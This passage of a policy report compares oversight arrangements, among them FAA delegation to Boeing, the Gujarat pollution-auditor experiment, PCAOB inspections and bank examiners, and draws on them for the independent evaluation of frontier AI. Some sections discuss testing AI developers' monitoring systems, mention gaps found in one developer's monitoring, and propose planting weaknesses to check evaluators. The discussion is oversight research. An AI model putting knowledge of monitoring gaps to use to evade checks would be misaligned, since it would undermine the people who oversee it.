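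These failures reinforced each other. Because the FAA had few experts on the project, it depended on the delegates to tell it what mattered, and the delegates worked for a company that wanted the aircraft approved quickly. Giving the delegates more access would not have helped, since people in their unit already had the information. The FAA had the legal power to demand a safer design, but the engineers who could have used that power didn't know they needed to.

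Not every inquiry blamed delegation. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and recommended improving it rather than abandoning it. The same system had approved many aircraft without a comparable disaster, and no inquiry could observe what would have happened if FAA staff had reviewed the 737 MAX alone. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had changed, and the aircraft still won approval. The case provides strong evidence of how delegation can fail but little evidence of how often it fails compared with direct inspection.

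The auditors in the Illinois and California laws can't be employees of the company they assess, so they are less exposed to the pressure that Boeing's delegates described. But they will also know much less about the company when they begin. An outside auditor in Illinois may need months of good access to learn what a Boeing delegate could have learned from a short conversation with coworkers.

### Reform and the partial return of delegation

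Congress kept the system but changed its rules through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own safety advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA can delegate decisions about a critical design feature, it has to review the feature, including the assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also prohibits managers from interfering with delegates and provides for fines if they do.

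These changes address each of the failures the inquiries found. The disclosure rules improve the government's access to information, the ban on interference protects delegates, and the review of critical features forces the agency to understand a design before delegating its approval. However, Boeing still employs the delegates and decides whether to promote them.

An expert panel that the act created reported on the results in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation against delegates harder but still possible. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault unconnected with MCAS.

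The FAA also took back a narrower power from Boeing's delegates, who used to certify that each finished aircraft matched the approved design and was safe to fly. The agency's own inspectors took over issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, while Boeing's delegates continued to approve design work. In September 2025, the FAA restored part of the power, and Boeing and the agency began issuing certificates for the two models in alternate weeks.

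Government inspectors and Boeing's delegates work in alternating weeks. They examine the same models from the same factories with similar access, and the calendar largely determines who gets which aircraft. This arrangement happens to meet many of the conditions for a fair comparison of overseers, although Boeing could still hold back a troublesome aircraft until its own week. If the FAA published the defects found in each group's aircraft, including those that airlines discovered later, people could directly measure whether the delegates miss or overlook faults that government inspectors catch.

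## Same auditors, different paymaster: the Gujarat pollution experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the private auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants, picked at random. Aircraft inspection still lacks this kind of comparison. The researchers checked the auditors' pollution readings against independent ones. Under both arrangements, the auditors had the same qualifications and the same right to enter the plants.

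### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily must hire a certified private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The board can close a plant that files no audit or exceeds its pollution limits.

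The system's rules included many of the safeguards that Illinois and California have now written into their AI laws, and some stricter ones. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports. But before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

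The prices help to explain why. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. The required sampling and laboratory analysis cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported, even though they had access to the plants.

### Four changes at once

The 473 plants were around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery moved 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

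- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

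The re-measurements also served as the study's estimate of true emissions. The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same places and with the same methods as the auditors, typically ten days later in the reformed system. They had little reason to protect the auditors' clients, since their own certificates covered a different class of plant. Near the end of the second year, they also re-measured pollution at plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors hadn't been told to expect it, and the regulator never saw the results.

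Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a college's doesn't show that the auditor lied, but the study had 1,118 matched pairs of readings. A more serious problem is that plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the college was. A plant could have run its filters for the audit and switched them off afterwards, which would make an honest auditor's reading look false. However, plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates, so this can't easily explain a difference between the two systems.

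### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of invented readings comes from suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust that leave a boiler's chimney. The limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 93% of readings within the limit, while the colleges found only 41% within it. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The colleges' readings did not cluster there, as they would have if the plants had kept their emissions just under the limit.

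| Auditors' readings compared with re-measurement | Plant chose and paid | Random assignment and central pay |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: extra share that auditors put within the limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 points |
| All pollutants: extra share that auditors put just below the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Particulates just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
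| Particulates just below the limit, according to re-measurement | 19% | 14% |

These are shares of readings, not of plants, because auditors measured several pollutants at each plant. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 81%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 31 points, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the reform didn't eliminate false reporting, and auditors in the reformed system still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

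About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between the plants that filed and those that didn't, the estimated reduction fell to 19 points, which is still large.

### The same firms under both systems

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems. Over the two years, the share of readings that the same firm reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants that had hired the firm directly. This rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. A stricter comparison, which measured each firm's readings against the colleges', found a difference in the same direction, but it had far less data and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

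The firms had the same skills and the same right to inspect at every plant, but their reports changed when the arrangements changed for who chose them, how they were paid and who checked their work. In the terms of the model at the start, access and the type of overseer stayed fixed while quality changed a great deal. A study comparing private auditors with government inspectors in Gujarat could have found the private auditors dreadful or fairly good, depending on which plants it sampled.

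The effect probably won't be the same size in other industries. Some of Gujarat's auditors had been selling reports for less than the cost of the measurements, so there was a lot of dishonesty to remove. An industry with better auditors would have less to gain.

### What the experiment can say about each part

Because every plant in the reformed system got all the changes at once, the lottery can't show which of them produced the effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. If auditors faced re-measurement but still depended on plants to rehire them, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the state assigned auditors but paid too little to cover the sampling, they still couldn't do it properly.

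The accuracy bonus began a year after the other reforms, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. When it started, reported pollution in the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary), while other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, and they had also just shown auditors their accuracy scores for the previous year. That feedback could have changed the auditors' behaviour even without the money.

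The evidence on re-measurement is more tentative. Audit firms that had recently faced a re-measurement became more accurate at plants that still hired them directly. They may have realised that somebody could check those plants too. If so, the threat of checking can work even when the plant pays. The experiment would also somewhat understate the reform's effect, because the reform improved auditing in both groups being compared.

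The fee rose by about 21,000 rupees per plant, but an auditor who had previously taken no samples would have had to spend about 26,000 more to do the work properly, so honest auditors didn't necessarily earn a larger profit. The comparison within firms also makes it unlikely that extra income alone made auditors more honest, since it would have affected a firm's audits at all its plants. The experiment can't show whether the result would have been the same if plants had paid the higher fee themselves, with the same checks.

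The Gujarat experiment did not test random assignment separately, but a study of Italian municipalities did. Until 2011, Italian mayors could choose the auditors of their municipal budgets. The national government then introduced random assignment, which reached each municipality when its auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this staggered timing to compare municipalities before and after the change. Those with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt, and the gains were larger where the auditor had been most at risk of capture by the mayor.

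Vannutelli measured municipal finances, not the accuracy of audit reports, so the Italian result is less direct evidence than Gujarat's. The gains were larger where the assigned auditor had more expertise. This suggests a risk in assigning auditors by lottery, which can replace a friendly auditor who knows the town's accounts with an independent one who doesn't.

### Whether the plants cleaned up

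About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, one standard deviation was about 200 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

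This result is more fragile than the one on reporting. A few very dirty plants that had hired their own auditors contributed much of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 and was only borderline significant. They defend the uncapped figure by pointing out that those plants had long records of violations and that other samples from them were also very high.

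The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for them. It issued closure warnings or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Moderately dirty plants had little to fear from a truthful report, so better reporting led to correction only where the regulator was willing to punish.

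A parallel trial supports this reading. Recently retired regulator staff roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, gives preliminary results showing that the regulator cited more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A later project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a modest improvement in compliance at high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

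One of these trials added visits by public inspectors and the other changed auditors' incentives, so comparing them doesn't show that private auditors work better than public inspectors. The gap between their estimates is also no bigger than the statistical error in the audit estimate alone. The trials do show that more visits by public inspectors didn't guarantee cleaner plants.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and checks on their work in January 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Duflo and colleagues had cautioned that the benefits could shrink over a longer period if the people repeating the auditors' measurements began to collude with them.

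### Factory auditors in global supply chains

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers obey rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

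Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer than other teams. This second effect is small, but it is relevant to the concern that evaluators who stay inside an AI company will start to see things as its staff do.

Teams also recorded more violations when their best-trained member had taken more in-house courses. Each extra course was associated with 2% more violations, or about one more per audit for every seven courses. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. Longer-serving auditors recorded more violations, though each extra year added less. Based on the published coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company recorded roughly a fifth more violations than a team whose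 longest-serving member had one year. All-male teams recorded about 5% fewer violations than all-female teams and 7% fewer than mixed teams.

The statistical model compares each factory with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between factories, such as industry or country. It also accounts for factories' tendency to have fewer violations at each successive audit. The company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably didn't send its strictest auditors to the worst factories. But the study had no random assignment. Brands usually decided who paid, and a brand might have begun charging a supplier when something else about the factory was changing. Short and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such influences and call for randomised experiments.

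They also had no equivalent of Gujarat's colleges to go back and count the real violations, so a longer list of violations could mean a more thorough auditor or a fussier one.

Who pays the auditor seems to matter much less here than in Gujarat, even allowing for the studies' different measures. This may be because suppliers often paid for audits they had not arranged. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, and they were the ones who wanted the results. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, though neither study tests this directly.

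### A similar trial with AI evaluators

The AI proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment comes from Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Leading developers would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. The plan would reproduce Gujarat's central payment and take the choice of evaluator away from the company, but it doesn't include a lottery or a budget for repeating the evaluators' work.

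The two changes would affect evaluators differently. Central payment would change little for METR, which takes no fee from developers, but assignment by the fund would make it less dependent on developers' invitations.

To find out whether such a fund made reports more truthful, somebody would have to compare assessments under both systems, and frontier AI offers very few of them. Suppose that each assessment ends in a verdict of safe or unsafe that a second team can check. Let p₁ be the share of false "safe" verdicts when the developer chooses the evaluator, and p₂ the share when the fund does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of assessments needed under each system is roughly

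n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With Gujarat's figures of 28.8% and 5.4%, the trial would need 37 assessments in each group, or 74 in all. If the improvement were half as large, it would need about 400 in all. Four developers that each released three models a year, with six kinds of risk to assess in each model, would provide 72 assessments a year. These would provide less evidence than 72 independent assessments, because verdicts on the same model, or by the same evaluator, tend to be similar.

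A trial this small would work better with both systems at every company. For each new model, a lottery could decide which risks go to an evaluator the fund assigns and which go to one the developer picks. That would keep differences between companies from skewing the results, much as the comparison within firms did in Gujarat. The few qualified evaluators would probably work under both systems, though, and might become more careful everywhere once they knew somebody was checking. That would make the benefit of assigning evaluators look smaller than it is.

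Re-measurement would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could test the same chimney ten days later. Within 24 hours, Anthropic had closed one of the gaps that David Rein found, so a second team arriving the following week would have missed it. The developer would have to preserve a copy of the model and the systems around it, and give the second team the same permissions as the first.

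Some kinds of assessment would be easier to repeat than others. AISI's successful hacking runs typically cost a few hundred dollars each in model use, so repeating a random fifth of them would be affordable. Repeating Rein's exercise would take another specialist three weeks, and few people have the skills.

Planting faults could be cheaper. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. The fund could hide known weaknesses in a copy of a developer's monitoring system and give the same copy to several evaluators.

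An accuracy bonus for AI evaluators would need more care than the one in Gujarat, where auditors earned more when their readings matched the colleges'. That made sense because both were measuring the same smoke. An AI evaluator paid to agree with a second team could lose money by reporting a subtle flaw that the second team missed. The fund would have to investigate each disagreement before deciding who was right.

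## Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

In Gujarat, unannounced repeat measurements helped keep private auditors honest. Companies listed in the United States have had a permanent check of this kind since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A private firm audits each company's accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firm. For years, some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, so the board could inspect some auditors but not others.

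Congress created the board after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. It is legally a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. Audit firms must register with it, give it access to their files and accept its penalties, so in practice it works much like a government agency.

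### What the inspectors do

Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another. According to *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019), the profession funded these reviews, and even the largest firms underwent one only every three years. Critics thought the reviewers lacked independence and enforcement was weak. The PCAOB now inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest every three years.

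Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the files, which record what the auditors checked and concluded. They also examine the firm's quality control system. If they find a possible deficiency in an audit, the firm can respond. If the response doesn't satisfy them, they include the deficiency in the inspection report without naming the client. The firm must then do the extra work needed to support its original opinion and change how it carries out future audits.

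The board, however, keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then. All four of the largest firms received such criticisms in their first inspections. The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but investors may never learn about a weakness that existed while the firm was approving accounts they relied on. By contrast, Anthropic's and OpenAI's rights to redact METR's reports protect confidential information whether or not the company fixes anything.

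### Admitted in some countries, shut out of others

The board must inspect every firm that audits a US-listed company, including firms abroad. InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections* reports that 911 foreign firms were registered with the board at the end of 2012. China and some European countries refused to admit the board's inspectors because of legal conflicts and concerns about sovereignty.

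Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals to compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. All of them audited foreign companies that were listed in the United States and registered with the SEC. American companies couldn't provide this comparison, since the board could inspect all of their auditors.

Lamoreaux used three measures of audit quality. The first was how often auditors issued a going-concern opinion, a warning that the client may not survive the coming year. Auditors have reason to avoid these warnings because they can frighten lenders and anger the client. The second was how often the audits reported material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's internal financial controls. The third was earnings management, the use of accounting discretion to make profits look better or steadier than they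 are. Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't yet turned into cash, and researchers usually estimate earnings management from the accruals that a company's circumstances don't explain.

Auditors open to American inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients managed earnings less. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between these auditors and those not open to inspection before inspections began. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so the American inspections seem to have helped even where auditors were already supervised at home.

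More warnings don't necessarily mean better audits, because a nervous auditor might warn about sound companies. The drop in earnings management makes this explanation less likely, but the measure of earnings management is itself an estimate.

Lamoreaux's result also concerns the possibility of an inspection, which can change an auditor's behaviour before anyone visits. *Blind Spots*, apparently an earlier version of the study, likens access to the threat of inspection. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, separated the effect of the threat from that of the visit. The companies they studied, in 55 countries, weren't listed in the United States but used foreign auditors registered with the board. A first inspection improved these companies' audits by more than the threat alone had. Changes in American rules for listed companies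 can't easily explain the improvement, since these companies weren't listed there. The improvement also suggests that audit firms changed their general methods and didn't just tidy up the files that inspectors might ask for.

Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* examined what happened to the finances of a similar group of companies. According to the trade publication CFO, the companies raised extra outside capital worth 0.5% of their assets and increased capital spending by 0.3% of assets.

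Governments admitted the inspectors at different times, so researchers can compare companies before and after a country allowed inspections. Foreign companies listed in the United States had a lower cost of equity capital if their auditors' home countries allowed inspections. The benefit was smaller for companies with better governance, which presumably needed the outside assurance less. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, which covers the years 2005 to 2017 and companies not listed in the United States, found that inspection access reduced the cost of public debt more than that of private debt. This makes sense because a bank can question a borrower directly, while bondholders rely more on published accounts.

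These staggered openings isolate the effect of access best, because lasting differences between countries drop out of the comparison. But the outcome measured is the cost of capital, and investors may also have been rewarding governments for becoming more open in other ways. Lamoreaux's study is more relevant here because it measures the audits themselves, and it is more convincing because the two groups were similar before inspections began. Its result could still reflect some other change that came after inspections began and affected only the countries that kept inspectors out.

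The audit firms didn't decide whether to admit the inspectors. A firm in China couldn't admit them in a good year and refuse them in a bad one, as an AI developer can. Companies could still choose where to list their shares and which auditor to hire, so the comparison isn't equivalent to random assignment.

In all of these studies, inspectors with access to an audit firm could also make it redo its work and penalise it. The studies suggest that b, the gain from access in the model at the start, is positive for an overseer with legal powers. An evaluator that can only write a report might achieve less with the same access.

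### Whether investors trusted the audits more

Gipper and colleagues studied the board's arrival in the United States through the stock market. Suppose a company announces higher profits than analysts expected. If investors trust the figure, the share price should rise more than if they suspect the company of inflating it. For each group of companies, the researchers estimated a version of

R = α + βS

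R is the share's return over the three days around the announcement, adjusted for movements in the wider market. S is the surprise, based on the difference between actual earnings per share and the median forecast. The constant α is the average return when there is no surprise, and β measures how strongly investors respond to a surprise.

After inspections began, β rose by almost 20% for American companies with large auditors, relative to foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board wasn't yet inspecting. In a hypothetical case, a surprise that had previously moved a share price by 5% would now move it by about 6%.

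Sarbanes-Oxley changed many other things at about the same time, including the rules on internal controls. But the increase was even stronger among companies exempt from the new requirement to have those controls audited. It also wasn't concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, who had the most reason to reassure investors on their own initiative. There was a similar increase among clients of small audit firms, whose first inspections by the board were spread over three years. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because it uses only American companies and barely overlaps with the start of the act's other rules. However, the board had access to all these firms, so the comparison measures only the effect of being inspected.

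The change from peer review to the PCAOB replaced one type of overseer with another, but it also brought more frequent inspections, stronger penalties and a different source of funding, so the 20% can't be attributed to the overseer being public. Investors may also have trusted the new inspectors more than their work deserved. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz had advised it, though the board didn't fund their research. The study didn't estimate whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

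### What Arthur Andersen knew about Enron

Enron hid debts and inflated its profits using partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, some of them run by its own finance chief. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, had approved Enron's accounts for years. Andersen had plenty of access, since its staff worked in Enron's offices and it had taken over much of Enron's internal auditing. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

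In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the finance chief's conflicts of interest and how much profit Enron was reporting from deals with his partnerships. An internal email about the meeting noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client. Soon afterwards, it removed Carl Bass from Enron matters because Enron had complained about him. Bass, an accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods.

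Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. A month later, its auditor, Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest peer review, which its rival Deloitte had carried out. But Andersen employees had shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It gave up auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. Only four large audit firms remained, which makes it harder to threaten any of them with closure.

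Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. An auditor can still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it in advance. That committee, which consists of independent directors, now hires the auditor and sets its fee, though the company still pays it. Managers had often controlled these decisions before. The lead partner on an audit must hand over after five years.

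### Why studies of consulting fees disagree

Enron is a single case, and studies of many companies don't consistently show that consulting fees corrupt auditors. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined companies in financial distress, where the auditor had to consider a going-concern warning. They found no significant link between consulting fees and whether the auditor issued a warning. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an unhappy client.

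In the same year, *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services had larger unexplained accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) re-examined this result. After adjusting the estimates of accruals for company performance, among other changes, it found no systematic evidence that the fees had compromised auditors' independence.

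The first two studies could both be right, because they measured different decisions. An auditor that gives no warning about a company that then goes bankrupt has made an obvious mistake, and shareholders may sue. But if it accepts a client's optimistic estimate of next year's bad debts, probably nobody will ever find out. Consulting fees could therefore influence small judgements without affecting the public warnings that DeFond and colleagues counted.

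The type of service may matter too. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined corrections to companies' published accounts. Companies that had paid their auditors more for tax services made fewer corrections, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditors more about the business. Companies that had paid more for unspecified other services made more corrections. The paper found no consistent link for internal auditing or the design of financial systems, both of which Congress had banned auditors from selling to the companies they audit.

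Rare failures can also disappear in an average. Suppose 500 distressed companies buy little consulting from their auditors, and 50 of them get a warning. Another 500 buy a lot, and because of the fees their auditors withhold one warning in ten, so only 45 get one. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least five warnings more often than not, so a study of this size would probably report no link. But five companies would have escaped a warning they deserved, and one of them could collapse on the scale of Enron.

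A more basic limitation is that every company in these studies paid for its own audit. The studies compare auditors that earned a lot from consulting with auditors that earned less, but both could lose the audit fee by upsetting the client. A finding that consulting adds no further pressure therefore doesn't show that the auditors were independent. Andersen's partners were also thinking about fees that Enron might pay later, which measures of the current year's consulting wouldn't include.

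Investors in audit firms could create a newer conflict of interest. In March 2026, a PCAOB member asked for views on how private equity stakes in these firms might affect their independence, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

### A smaller PCAOB

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. The board survived but has shrunk. The SEC (2026) approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the board, down $37.6 million from the year before. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* projected that staff would fall from 864 to 817 over the year. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that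 the board approved a further cut in November, which the SEC must also approve. Spending would then be about 12% below the 2025 budget.

The SEC also replaced most of the board in January. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY, one of the four largest audit firms. He knows how audits work, but he now supervises his former employer. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he proposes using each firm's internal assessments to identify the clients and accounts that most need inspection. He thinks this could let the board inspect more audits, but inspectors would then depend on the firms to tell them where to look, much as the Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing's delegates.

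Other changes would remove outside checks. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In August, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

The SEC is setting up its own group to investigate violations of auditing standards. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the job of punishing auditors may be moving there from the PCAOB, though the SEC hasn't announced such a transfer. One advantage could be that cases become public sooner, because the PCAOB, unlike the SEC, must keep its investigations confidential until it reaches a settlement or final decision. The SEC's chief accountant said that audit firms drag cases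 out to delay publicity. But the PCAOB still has its disciplinary powers, and Plotnick's *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (2026) reports that a federal court ruled in its favour against two anonymous auditors in September.

It's too early to know whether a smaller board will inspect less effectively. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports the board's own conclusion that audits were still improving that year, but most of these changes came later. If inspectors find fewer deficiencies in 2027, it could be because audits improved or because inspections became less thorough.

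### How the inspectors got into China

A 2020 US law threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges if the PCAOB couldn't inspect their auditors. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* puts the number of companies at risk at about 200. Under this pressure, China allowed complete inspections for the first time in 2022. The first ones covered eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, according to Caproasia's *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms* (2022). The board later reported significant deficiencies in seven of them. Inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so these weren't a representative sample of either firm's work, but the board couldn't have found the deficiencies without access to the firms' files.

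The agreement was still in force in October 2026, when Logothetis watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). But American officials don't entirely trust it. In February, the SEC's chairman said the new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026).

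### A public inspector behind private auditors

The access studies are good evidence that a public inspector can improve private audits, even if companies still pay their auditors. A government that can't or won't set up a central fund for AI evaluators could therefore still usefully inspect them, which would take far fewer people than testing every model itself. California's register of AI auditors lets the state investigate complaints, but a lenient auditor's clients are unlikely to complain, so a government would also have reason to inspect routinely, as the PCAOB does.

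An inspector of AI evaluators would need to see their evidence. For example, the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose couldn't judge David Rein's test of Anthropic's monitoring from what METR published. It would need the right to read his unredacted report and the notes behind it, and AI developers would have to accept that right when they hired or invited an evaluator. Without that access, it couldn't fully inspect evaluators, just as the PCAOB couldn't fully inspect Chinese auditors before 2022.

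A public inspector of AI evaluators would also need money that neither the evaluators nor the developers could withhold. The PCAOB's fee is compulsory, so the industry can't withhold it, but the SEC decides how much the board can collect and spend, and in 2026 it cut the fee by 18.4%. A public inspector can be independent of the industry and still lose staff because a new government thinks it costs too much.

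## Same banks, different supervisors: state and federal examiners in the United States

Testing the identity effect requires changing the overseer while holding access steady, which neither the Gujarat experiment nor the PCAOB studies did. American bank supervision comes closest. State-chartered banks, which make up most banks in the United States, are supervised by both the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. To cut paperwork, a 1994 law let the two supervisors alternate examinations, which take place 12 or 18 months apart, depending mainly on the bank's size.

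State and federal examiners enforce the same safety rules and use the same rating scale. Both visit the bank, read its documents, review its loans and question its managers, so they have roughly equal access. The bank can't choose which of them comes next. A consistent difference between their ratings of the same bank estimates c in the model at the start.

The lack of choice matters because banks shop for supervisors when they can. Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, moved to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after the two agencies supervising it became more critical of its lending.

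### One bank in ten, one point worse

Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating, named after the six things examiners assess: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The scale runs from 1 (best) to 5. A bank rated 3 or worse concerns supervisors, and it may pay more for deposit insurance and find it harder to get a merger approved.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 state-chartered banks from 1996 to 2010. The study appeared in a journal the following year. The banks all had a rating of 1 or 2 at their previous examination, since weaker banks leave the rotation. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

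rating = bank's usual rating + effect of the quarter + d × F

where F is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. The first term removes lasting differences between banks, and the second removes changes that affect all banks at once, such as a recession.

Federal examiners rated banks an estimated 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.12. That is equivalent to rating one bank in ten a full point worse. Ratings seldom change, so even this gap is about a third of the standard deviation of a typical bank's ratings over time. The gap was widest for management, where examiners rely most on judgement, and narrowest for liquidity.

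| Changes in rating, 1996–2010 | Made by the federal agency | Made by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 476 | 179 |
| Downgrades, banks shared with the FDIC | 3,189 | 2,102 |
| All downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 |
| All upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 |

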